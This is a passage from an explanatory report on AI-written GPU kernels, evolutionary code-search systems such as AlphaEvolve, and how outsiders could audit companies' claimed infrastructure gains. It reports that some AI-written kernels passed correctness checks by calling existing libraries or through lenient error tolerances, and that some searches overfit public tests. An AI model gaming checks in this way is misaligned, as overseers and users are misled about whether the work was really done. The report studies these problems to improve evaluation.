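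Six AI agents had to write kernels in FlyDSL, a language that was almost certainly rare in their training data. The four strongest did as follows:

| Model | Correct kernels | Speed relative to PyTorch's compiler | Speed relative to Alibaba's deployed kernel | Weighted share of the chip's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0% | 2.29 | 0.99 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 3.06 | 0.85 | 10.7% |
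| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.8% | 1.10 | 0.19 | 4.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.5% | 0.94 | 0.33 | 4.3% |

The speeds are medians over the operations for which a model produced correct kernels. GPT-5.5's kernels were three times as fast as the output of PyTorch's compiler but slower than what Alibaba already used. A company that compared them only with the compiler's output would think it had found a large gain. The correctness column also overstates the models' success, because some kernels passed by calling PyTorch or a vendor's library. Qwen3.7-Max's submissions spent only 43.8% of their running time in FlyDSL code.

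Yang and colleagues timed the kernels in a controlled sandbox and didn't install them in Alibaba's service, so their results show how far the kernels were from production quality but not how much of a gain would remain in production. Their correctness check allows an absolute error of 0.01, the same KernelBench setting that accepted the wrong softmax kernels. They don't report whether any of their operations has outputs small enough for this tolerance to hide errors.

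Agarwal and colleagues measured how much of a model's running time new kernels could affect. They assumed that existing libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and convolution were already close to optimal. That left 9 to 17% of the running time open to improvement in the transformers they profiled, compared with 58% in a recommendation model that was answering requests. They multiplied these shares by the success rate and typical speedup of AI-written kernels, and projected savings of 8.6% for the recommendation model and 1.3 to 2.5% for the transformers. The transformer projections appear to use the success rate and speedup from recommendation kernels, which are higher than those from KernelBench. With the KernelBench values, the projected savings fall to roughly 0.6 to 1.2%.

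These shares may help explain why Meta reported a much larger gain than Google. If Meta's advertising gain came from kernels alone, it would need a share of 37.5% of running time. The recommendation model that Agarwal and colleagues profiled exceeded that share, but none of the transformers they profiled did. Google's 1% saving on Gemini came from matrix multiplication, which Agarwal and colleagues had counted as finished, so their projections aren't a strict upper limit for a company that writes its own libraries.

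### Scarce asset or ordinary engineering?

The evaluator may be the scarce resource, and outsiders may be unable to match the companies' gains without it. Alibaba's benchmark needed 1,303 recordings from a working fleet, and Google's scheduler search needed a simulator and records of past jobs. Even Google's experts took months to state some of their problems well. Yang and colleagues have published their benchmark, but its weights reflect Alibaba's traffic, so another company would have to record its own.

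For kernels, there is good evidence that any team with a real workload can build an evaluator. Zeng and colleagues needed only a model, a GPU and a script. Agarwal and colleagues, a team of three with two A100 GPUs, built stricter checks than KernelBench's and 12 new problems for recommendation models. The basic precautions are simple: filling the memory with random values, timing the winning kernel again, testing a known-good kernel, and running the whole model before believing a speedup. But three careful people still made ten measurement errors in 19 experiments, so the work takes time even when it requires no confidential information.

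For kernels, the second view seems closer to the truth. A laboratory that runs its own models can measure whether a new kernel makes them faster, and that measurement is more relevant to it than any company's benchmark. Schedulers and request routing are harder to test, because a useful test has to reproduce how thousands of jobs or users compete for machines. Only organisations that run such systems have the records to build that test, though they are also the only ones that need it.

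A good evaluator doesn't guarantee good results either, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KLineage*. They gave three kernel-writing systems the same tests and the same budget on five operations and two NVIDIA GPUs. Their own system, which had learned optimization rules by taking expert kernels apart step by step, produced kernels 1.12 times as fast as the vendor's. AccelOpt, the system from the Trainium work, reached 0.54 times the vendor's speed, and a third system reached 0.25. The comparison favours KLineage, because its rules came from expert kernels for the same five operations. On five operations it hadn't learned from, its kernels for the H100 were still 1.73 times as fast as those of an agent that could read the experts' source code.

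## Can outsiders rebuild or rent the search loop?

KLineage had learned from expert kernels before it was compared with AccelOpt, so its lead is weak evidence about how much the search loop matters. Outsiders need AlphaEvolve or something equally good if the loop's design matters a lot, but a short script and a rented model may be enough if it matters little. They can now try both approaches, because several groups have published open versions of the loop and Google rents out AlphaEvolve.

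### DeepMind's ablations

An ablation removes one part of a system to measure how much worse the rest performs. Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on two mathematical tasks, finding ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications and the kissing number problem. The kissing number is the most equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. For coins on a table, it is six. In 11 dimensions it is unknown, but AlphaEvolve improved the best known arrangement from 592 balls to 593.

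On matrix multiplication, they removed five parts, one at a time:

| Part removed | What AlphaEvolve did instead |
|---|---|
| Evolution | Started from the same program in every prompt |
| Background | Worked without extra information about the problem |
| Editing whole files | Changed only the function that measures a solution's error |
| Mixture of models | Used a single small model |
| Evolving instructions | Used only instructions that people had written |

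Each removal made the results clearly worse. The researchers tried only the first two on the kissing number problem, and both hurt there too. They ran every setting three times with different random seeds, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But they plot the scores against a percentage of a computing budget whose size they don't give, so a laboratory with a hundredth of Google's budget can't tell whether the same parts would matter as much to it.

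None of these tests used the scheduler, the kernels or the TPU circuit, and the loop may matter less for those. The best matrix multiplication program came from 15 successive changes, so a system that returned to the starting program each time would have had little chance of finding it. But Google's scheduling rule is seven lines long, and a good model might write a competitive one from scratch if it had a few hundred separate attempts. Google has the simulator to test this, but hasn't published such a test.

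### Open versions on the published problems

Google hasn't released AlphaEvolve's code, so other groups rebuilt the loop from the white paper. OpenEvolve reproduces the published design. ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, the company behind the AI CUDA Engineer, aims to find good programs in fewer attempts. CodeEvolve comes from the Brazilian company Inter&Co and two universities. At each step, it either has a model refine a high-scoring program, with that program's recent ancestors as context, or has a model rewrite the instructions and try something new. It tries new approaches more often when scores stop improving.

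The math problems in the white paper are convenient for comparing these systems because anyone can check an answer. In one problem, a program must place 26 circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The answer is 78 numbers, a position and a radius for each circle, and a few lines of code can confirm that no circles overlap or cross the square's edge.

*CodeEvolve* reports a result at least as good as AlphaEvolve's on five of nine such problems. Its winning margins are tiny. For the 26 circles, it reached 2.63598 against AlphaEvolve's 2.63586, about 0.005% higher. Two of its four losses were on autocorrelation inequalities, which concern how evenly a function can overlap with copies of itself, and one of these losses was large (0.881 against 0.961, where higher is better). This isn't a controlled comparison, because AlphaEvolve's budget on these problems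 is unknown and CodeEvolve's developers knew the scores they had to beat.

CodeEvolve's developers also ran CodeEvolve, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve three times each with the same budget and the same open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of the nine problems, OpenEvolve on two and ShinkaEvolve on one. The comparison probably favours CodeEvolve somewhat, because its developers ran it themselves, with a model they had already used to refine their system.

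The costs were small, as these figures for CodeEvolve's best run on each problem show:

| | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a result at least as good as AlphaEvolve's | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Cost per problem | $2 to $27 | $17 to $77 |
| Cost of all nine | about $110 | about $514 |
| Time per problem | 2 to 54 hours | 6 to 19 hours |

A user would also have to pay for the runs that did worse. A university group can still afford this, and the open model reached AlphaEvolve's circle-packing scores at one-eighth to one-fifth of Gemini's cost.

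CodeEvolve's developers also ran ablations and conclude that its parts work only in combination. On the 32-circle problem, the full system beat AlphaEvolve's score, while the versions without evolution, without exchange between populations or without the archive that preserves variety did not. But in a later analysis, two of three runs of the full system beat AlphaEvolve by 0.055% and the third fell short by 0.16%. Because the full system sometimes falls short too, three runs per version can't reliably show which parts it needs.

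One of CodeEvolve's other tests is closer to infrastructure. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule has to put each into a bin without knowing what comes next. Borg has much the same problem with jobs and machines, except that it has to consider memory as well as processors. CodeEvolve's rule was compared with the published results of an older open system, Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), in percentage above the theoretical minimum:

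| Items | Bin size | CodeEvolve, best run | EoH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 4.18% | 2.24% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.22% | 0.61% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.00% | 2.13% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.20% | 0.61% |

Each rule was better on one bin size and clearly worse on the other. An open loop can therefore find good packing rules, but a company would have to run the search on its own mix of jobs and machines.

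### Would a simpler loop do?

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. In random sampling, the model answers the same prompt many times, and the researchers keep the best program. In sequential sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, then receives a random selection of those that ran without errors and writes another batch. The central idea of a search loop is to favor high-scoring programs as starting points, and neither method does this. ShinkaEvolve has tens of settings to adjust, sequential sampling has three, and random sampling has none. Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, and Risi works there, so neither had an obvious motive to make ShinkaEvolve look bad.

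All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models, had $20 per problem, and received the same prompt with little expert advice. These are the results on four of the nine problems, next to AlphaEvolve's reported ones:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
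| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and random sampling did so on four. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported result on four problems, while ShinkaEvolve did so on three. The simple methods can write and test many programs at once, so they took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

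Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and results vary between runs. In a separate test on the 26-circle problem, ShinkaEvolve reached the best known score in one of three runs with the short prompt and in all three with its default prompt. The default prompt gives the best known result, suggests larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and names a suitable optimization library. So when two systems use different prompts, the better result may come from the prompt's advice rather than the search loop.

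They got an even larger effect by changing the problem. AlphaEvolve improved the uncertainty inequality, a problem from Fourier analysis, from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and every method they tried stopped at 0.3521. They then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimize. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, about twenty times AlphaEvolve's improvement. The encryption work on TPUs also succeeded only after people widened the part of the calculation that AlphaEvolve could change.

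The kissing number problem is a reason not to dismiss the loop, because all three methods stayed far below AlphaEvolve's 593. Gideoni and colleagues observe that models usually construct an arrangement from scratch, at least in their first answer, instead of extending a known one. On many of its mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve gave each new program the best arrangement so far and a fixed time to improve it, such as 1,000 seconds, so progress accumulated. DeepMind ran its ablations on the kissing number problem and matrix multiplication, which also needed a long series of improvements. That may be why evolution seemed so important in those tests.

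Strong models may also need less help from a search loop. CodeEvolve's ablations, in which an elaborate loop did better, used a fairly small open model, whereas the simple methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Trainium results fit this explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well with repeated prompts as inside AccelOpt's loop, though repeated prompting cost more.

The other comparison most relevant to infrastructure uses ten programming-contest problems, hard optimization tasks whose solutions should be good but need not be perfect. With 50 programs per problem, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. Gideoni and colleagues think ShinkaEvolve's strict sequence of steps may commit it to poor ideas early. In machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit and one GPU, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a search system built for such competitions, on six of ten.

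They expect the same pattern at larger budgets, citing a 2026 paper on mathematical proofs in which a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. Google can spend far more than that on a kernel, where each test may occupy a chip for hours. When testing a candidate costs much more than writing it, a loop that needs half as many candidates halves the testing bill, even if its final result is no better.

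### Where a search spends its budget

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens during a search as well as the final score. They recorded 121 runs of four open systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, with five models. The 16 tasks were six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems, and each run lasted 100 rounds.

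The winning program was typically only four to six changes away from the starting program, so most rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to it. About 30% of the lines that the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same branch, usually about five rounds before. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Some of these reversals were probably sensible, because a model may delete something useful and need it back. But the pattern appeared with every system and every model, and a loop that kept a record of deleted code might avoid some of the repetition.

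The most common type of edit was tuning, which means changing a number without changing the method. In the sorting example from the beginning, changing the length cutoff for a "short" piece is tuning, while switching to merging changes the method. Changes to a program's overall design or efficiency were rarer, but had about 1.5 to 1.6 times the odds of raising the score.

A conventional optimization program can tune a program's numbers more cheaply than a language model can. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs, asked a model once which numbers were adjustable, and let a standard optimizer try 24 settings. For 13 of 15 programs, this equalled or beat the full run's best score. In the most extreme case, the tuned program reached 0.886, compared with 0.521 for the full run. Google's compiler experiments also saved time by dividing the work between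 a model and an optimizer in this way.

The contest problems have public tests, which guide the search, and hidden tests. Two of the four systems, on at least 30% of the problems, did worse on the hidden tests than their public scores implied. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

Repeating a search is also unlikely to produce the same program. Pelleriti and colleagues selected 36 points where a run had found a new best program and, for each, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its programs typically reached about 76% of the original score.

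Sometimes the loop stops making progress almost immediately. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used an open reproduction of AlphaEvolve to improve a program that predicts the properties of molecules. After 100 rounds, the score had risen from 0.791 to 0.797, and the best program was a direct descendant of the starting one. Their own system, which searches the web for research before each change, reached 0.815.

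That system's gains on nine tasks ranged from 0.4% to 666%, and much of the range came from differences in the starting programs. The 666% gain was over a circle-packing program written for exactly 26 circles, which often failed for other numbers. One of the smallest gains, 0.42%, was over a very recent method that was already among the best.

### Renting AlphaEvolve from Google

Companies that don't want to run an open-source search loop can rent AlphaEvolve from Google Cloud. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google supplies the models, the database of programs, the component that assembles prompts and the software that connects them. The customer has to design and build the evaluator.

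According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the customer's software requests a candidate program from the service, runs it on the customer's own machines, and sends back the scores with short notes, such as a compiler error, before requesting the next one. Google therefore receives the code and the scores, but the test data and the hardware can stay with the customer. A company with a private chip could use the service without giving Google access to the chip, although the model would need written information about it.

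The service has limits that the white paper doesn't mention for Google's internal version:

| | White paper, 2025 | Cloud service, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per search | Thousands are enough | Up to 100,000 (100 by default) |
| Candidates in parallel | No limit given | Up to 30 |
| Length of a search | No limit given | Up to seven days (one by default) |
| Test of one candidate | Around 100 compute-hours is feasible | Google advises stopping after 30 minutes |
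| Models | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | One or two of six newer Gemini models |

A customer who tests 30 candidates in parallel for seven days has 5,040 hours of testing time, enough for about 10,000 candidates at half an hour each. According to the white paper, thousands are sufficient. Testing all 100,000 would mean finishing each candidate in about three minutes, so the number of programs is rarely the limit.

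Compute-heavy tests are harder to fit in. To use 100 compute-hours on a candidate within 30 minutes, a customer has to spread the test over 200 machines. Testing 30 candidates at once would take 6,000, more than most organisations can spare. The encryption kernel searches are more realistic, since each used at most 2,400 chip-hours, which would take up to 80 hours on 30 chips, well within the seven-day limit. A customer can also run up to 30 searches at once in each region. Finished searches can be resumed, so seven days may not be a hard limit.

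Customers of the cloud service get better models than Google had when it developed its scheduling rule, before Gemini 2.0. The service offers models up to Gemini 4 Argon, which becomes the default for searches started on or after 26 October 2026.

Much of Google's advice concerns work that the customer has to do first. Google Cloud recommends using an ordinary coding agent to fix bugs in the starting program and the evaluator, then feeding the evaluator broken programs to make sure it rejects them. The evaluator should give the same code the same score every time, which is difficult if the score is a running time. The program should have fewer than about 4,000 to 5,000 lines. Google's safety filters can also drop a candidate without an error message, for example when an error log contains security-related phrases, and the customer's software may then wait indefinitely.

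Google also advises customers not to start from a program they have already heavily optimized, because the search will have little room to improve it. This is sensible for the search but can make the reported gain misleading. Suppose a firm's tuned program takes 10 seconds and a plain version takes 20. If a search that starts from the plain version reaches 9 seconds, the result is 2.2 times as fast as the plain version but only 1.11 times as fast as the program the firm already had. The advice also doesn't always hold. In Google's compiler experiments, Gemini 3 Pro beat the standard inlining rule only when it started from the best rule of an earlier search.

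### What the customers already had

Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, quote 16 organisations that used the service before its general release in July 2026. The organisations applied it to their own systems, and some of the reported gains are large. The post advertises the service, and its figures come from the customers or from Google.

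| Organisation | Reported result | What it already had |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna, a payments company | Doubled the throughput of one of its largest machine learning pipelines and improved the model's quality | A working pipeline that had to produce reproducible results |
| Schrödinger, which makes drug-discovery software | Four times the speed of molecular discovery | A model that calculates the forces between atoms |
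| FM Logistic, which runs warehouses | Improved routing by 10.4% and saved over 15,000 km of staff travel | A routing method it describes as highly optimized |
| JetBrains, which makes programming tools | Improved the performance of its tools by over 15–20% | Its own benchmark, and engineers who review each change |
| Coolblue, an online shop | Cut the error of its demand forecast by over 5% | A 28-day forecast in daily use |

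Klarna's case is the closest to the gains that AI developers report. The search tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, including rewrites that Klarna says "no engineer would have tried". Scoring about 290 versions of a large training pipeline every day required a lot of spare computing power and a short test that measured quality reliably. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius don't describe the original code, so the doubling could be a big achievement or a sign that the old pipeline was slow.

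FM Logistic's 10.4% gain is smaller but may be more impressive, because the company says it improved on a baseline where further gains are hard to find. If the 15,000 km saved is the full 10.4%, staff had been travelling about 144,000 km, over a period the post doesn't give. Schrödinger's claims are harder to reconcile. Its technical lead says faster calculations let companies screen molecules in days instead of months, but a fourfold speedup would only cut two months to two weeks. The months may refer to methods that don't use machine learning.

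Two other cases concern AI infrastructure directly. Pebble used AlphaEvolve to improve the predictions of a public NVIDIA tool that recommends how to set up GPUs for serving a model. The tool had multiplied all its estimates by 0.8, whatever the workload, and the replacement cut the prediction error by 56%. A single constant was an easy baseline to beat, as was OpenAI's fixed number of pieces per request. Pebble does not report faster serving. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used AlphaEvolve to write GPU kernels on Frontier, one of the world's largest supercomputers. The lab explored many candidates in parallel and calls the work an encouraging first step, but gives no speedup figure.

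Some customers also had help from Google. PacBio, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, reports 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants. But the program it improved came from Google Research, and PacBio credits "the Google team" with finding the solution. Oak Ridge worked in partnership with Google DeepMind.

All 16 organisations had their own working code or data, and a problem that a program could score. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius don't report how many early customers found no improvement, or any comparison with an open loop or with a model that simply answered the same prompt many times. Any of these organisations could run that comparison with the evaluator it has already built. For the mathematical problems, $20 per method was enough.

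## Can anyone outside reproduce or check the reported gains?

Klarna and JetBrains can find out whether AlphaEvolve helps them by running it on their own code. That tells them little about whether Google really recovered 0.7% of its computing capacity. The table shows how far outsiders could rerun, transfer or check seven of the main claims as of November 2026:

| Claim | Published | Missing | Rerun | Transfer | Check |
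|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Borg rule recovers 0.7% of fleet capacity | The winning rule | The old rule, the simulator, recent job records, fleet measurements | No | Yes, on any cluster | Only with access to the fleet |
| Google's tiling rule makes a Gemini kernel 23% faster and cuts training time by 1% | The method and both percentages | The kernel, both rules, the matrix shapes | No | Yes, on rented TPUs | Only inside Google |
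| AlphaEvolve simplified a TPU circuit | A description of the change | Both versions of the circuit, the area and power saved | No | Yes, on open circuit designs | Only inside Google |
| AlphaEvolve made a FlashAttention kernel 32% faster | The method and the percentage | Both versions of the code, the model's configuration | No | Yes, on any GPU | Possible if Google released both versions |
| KernelEvolve raised the throughput of two Meta advertising models by over 60% and over 25% | The system's design, the code of one convolution kernel | The models, the traffic, the other kernels, MTIA chips | Only the convolution kernel | Yes, on GPUs | Only inside Meta |
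| OpenAI's load-balancing rules speed up token generation by over 20% | One paragraph | The rules, the traffic, the meaning of "speed" | No | Yes, for anyone who serves a model to many users | Only inside OpenAI |
| Claude makes training code 52 times as fast in a test | Average scores, an estimate for a skilled person | The starting code, the hardware, the time allowed | No | Partly, on similar code | Possible if Anthropic lent the task to an evaluator |

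A "yes" under transfer means that outsiders can try, and some have succeeded, with Trainium kernels and with complete language models. But no outsider can yet confirm any of the seven headline figures.

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. The running time of an attention kernel depends on the sizes of the matrices and hardly at all on the numbers in them. Google could therefore publish the old and new FlashAttention code with random inputs, and anyone with the right GPU could time both in minutes. This would reveal the shape of one model's layers, which may be why Google hasn't done it. The Borg claim would be much harder for outsiders to check, because the evidence for it comes from Google's own fleet.

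Companies also choose which results to announce. According to *KernelEvolve*, Meta often runs more than 1,500 different models to rank ads, but it has published production throughput gains for only two. Even an outsider who managed to confirm the 60% figure wouldn't know whether the system sped up most of the other models by a similar amount or did little for them.

### Replaying the Borg rule on old jobs

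Outsiders can check the scheduling rule most thoroughly, because Google has published both the rule and records of real jobs. In 2011 Google released about a month of records from one cluster of roughly 12,500 machines, and it later released records from eight clusters for May 2019. The records list the processors and memory each job requested, when it started and stopped, and the capacity of each machine.

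Google rescaled these numbers to hide the true size of its machines, but this doesn't affect the published rule, which uses only ratios. For example, a job that needs 4 of a machine's 8 free processors has *c* = 0.5. If Google divides every processor count by 64, the job needs 0.0625 of 0.125, and *c* is still 0.5. The same holds for memory.

A researcher could replay the records in a simulator. It would place each job, in recorded order, on the machine that the rule scores highest among those with room, and free the space when the job ends. At intervals, it would add copies of typical jobs until no more fit, then count the processors and memory left over. Repeating the replay with another rule, such as "best fit", which picks the fullest machine that still has room, would show which rule leaves less capacity unused.

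The researcher would have to guess at some details. Borg lets the jobs on a machine request more in total than the machine has, because jobs rarely use everything they request. The rule that Novikov and colleagues published refers to a machine's "free" processors, but they don't say whether these are the processors no job has requested or the ones the jobs are unlikely to use. Suppose the jobs on a 100-processor machine have requested 90 and are using 50. A new job that needs 5 has a *c* of 0.5 on the first reading and 0.1 on the second, which can change the ranking. The records also disguise some jobs' special requirements, such as a particular type of machine.

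Even a perfect replay couldn't confirm the 0.7%, because that figure is the gain over an old rule that Google has never published. Suppose that in the replay best fit strands 8% of capacity and AlphaEvolve's rule strands 6%. The improvement is 0.7 percentage points if Google's old rule would have stranded 6.7%, but zero if it would have stranded 6%. A researcher running the replay would see 8% and 6% in both cases.

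The records are also from 2019, whereas Novikov and colleagues tested the rule on recent jobs and describe it as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity. If it did badly on the older jobs, Google could reasonably answer that its fleet has changed. Replaying the records would be more useful to another organisation deciding whether to adopt the rule, particularly its unusual preference for the emptiest of several well-matched machines. Independent tests of the rule are hard to find, although one may exist in the academic literature.

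An auditor inside Google could settle whether the 0.7% gain is real by running an experiment. Each cluster schedules its own jobs, so Google could put a random half of its clusters back on the old rule for a week while the auditor compared the two groups. If the stranded share varies from cluster to cluster with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and each group has 50 clusters, the standard error of the difference is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2 points, so a true gain of 0.7 points would be easy to detect. If the 0.7% is right, Google would lose about 0.35% of its capacity during that week.

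Comparing the fleet today with the fleet before the rule would be less reliable, because Google keeps changing the scheduler and the comparison would mix the rule's effect with those of other changes. For example, Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes another ranking method that Google has put into Borg. The method predicts how long each virtual machine (a share of a computer that behaves like a separate one) will keep running, and prefers computers whose virtual machines should all finish at about the same time, so that more computers become completely empty.

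### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

A long argument over an earlier Google system shows how little a partial release can settle. In June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in *Nature*. The positions of a chip's large components, such as memory blocks, determine the length of its wires, which affects its speed and power use. The Google system placed these components one at a time and learned by trial and error from a score based on wire length and crowding. It practised on earlier designs before starting on a new chip, a step called pre-training. The team reported that in under six hours it produced layouts for TPU components that were as good as or better than those of human experts.

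Google published code for the system in 2022 but supplied some of it only in compiled form and kept the TPU designs private. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts and ran the system on public chip designs. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they found that a commercial layout tool generally did better, as did simulated annealing in many cases, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps those that help. Igor Markov, who works for the chip-software company Synopsys, also concluded in a 2024 article in *Communications of the ACM* that the *Nature* claims didn't hold up.

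Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had never run the method that *Nature* described. They said the group had skipped pre-training, used one-twentieth as many processes to gather experience for the system and half as many GPUs, stopped training too early, and tested on older types of chip. Each of these could make a learning system look worse than it is. But Google didn't release a pre-trained model until 2024, after the group had done its work, and nobody outside Google had the TPU designs to train on.

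*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in 2023 and investigated. It did not retract the paper, and in 2024 it published an addendum by the Google researchers that clarified the method. Google says it has used the system's layouts in later TPUs, so the system evidently produces usable layouts. But nobody has publicly compared it with strong alternatives on the TPU designs behind the original claim, and at the end of 2024 the two sides still disagreed about whether the system was better.

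A failed rerun can mean that the claim was wrong, that the rerun used too few resources, or that the target was different. The San Diego group had public code and several years of expertise in chip layout, and still couldn't settle which explanation was right to everyone's satisfaction. An outsider who rebuilt AlphaEvolve and failed to speed up a TPU kernel by 23% would find this even harder without Google's loop or its kernel. Similarly, if the Borg rule did poorly on the 2019 records, people would dispute whether those records were a fair test.

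### Why companies keep the material private

Some of the reasons for secrecy are commercial. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive, and adds that malicious actors could use some of the company's other information. Faster serving code is worth money to a rival because it lets the rival answer more requests with the same chips.

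Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also defends the redactions in METR's report on safety grounds. ETV Bharat reports that he accepts they make METR's work harder to check, but thinks that helping rivals go faster would worsen the risks METR worries about. The argument could be right even though it suits Anthropic, whose lead the secrecy also protects. It applies more strongly to a general method for speeding up research than to one kernel.

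Practical problems also make the gains hard to reproduce outside the company. Production code depends on internal libraries, so a company would have to separate it from them before anyone else could run it. Traffic records include what people asked a chatbot or which advertisements they saw, and even the lengths and times of requests can reveal something about customers. An MTIA kernel is of little use to people who can't buy the chip.

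These reasons don't explain everything that is missing. In a sentence each, OpenAI could say what its 20% measures and Google could say how it arrived at its 23% and 1%, without telling a rival how to achieve any of them. It would also help to know how many searches found nothing worth installing, which would reveal little about the successful ones.

### Partial substitutes for a full release

An independent group could check claims about a model's skill with a secret test of its own. Anthropic's training-code task would suit this well. The group could write several inefficient training programs, give each to Claude, rival models and experienced engineers under the same time limit, and publish the speedups. It would keep the programs private until the round ended, so that models couldn't train on them beforehand, then release them and write new ones for the next round. The scores would let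 readers compare companies' models, but wouldn't show whether anyone's training runs had become cheaper.

Companies could also publish an evaluator without the private data. If Google released its fleet simulator, researchers could load it with the public 2019 records and run the new rule the way Google did. They would learn what Google counts as free and stranded capacity, and could look for flaws like those in the cache simulator and KernelBench. OpenAI already does a small part of this by releasing FpSan, its tool for checking kernels. The encryption work on TPUs went further, because anyone can time the resulting changes to a public library.

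Neither substitute works for figures that depend on a live system, such as the 0.7% or Andromeda's throughput. Someone independent needs access to the system itself to check those.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, proposes a procedure for outside checks in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The developer should state specific safety claims, and outside evaluators should try to verify or falsify each one and publish the results. An infrastructure gain fits this procedure more easily than most safety claims do, because the company has already expressed it as a number.

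### What METR could and couldn't check at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing so far to an audit of AI speeding up a developer's own work. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying the scores of unreleased models, the growth of training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or the unreleased models.

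METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica adds that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of it.

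Access also let METR discount some of Anthropic's more dramatic evidence. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them and one person's speedup doesn't carry over to the whole company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

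Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models is the best example of what outsiders can learn from access to private material. In the public version from August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one main indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but readers would have learned more from "about 2".

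METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It had been harsher about the previous report. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

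The public still has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose this, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether another team would have reached the same estimate.

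Redaction would probably weaken an audit of an infrastructure claim less than it weakened METR's assessment. METR had to weigh many ambiguous signs and then defend its judgment without showing them. An auditor of the Borg rule would measure a quantity that Google has already announced. Publishing the result, whether 0.7% or 0.3%, would reveal nothing else about Google's fleet, and readers would need to trust only that the auditor was competent and independent.

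### Embedded evaluators

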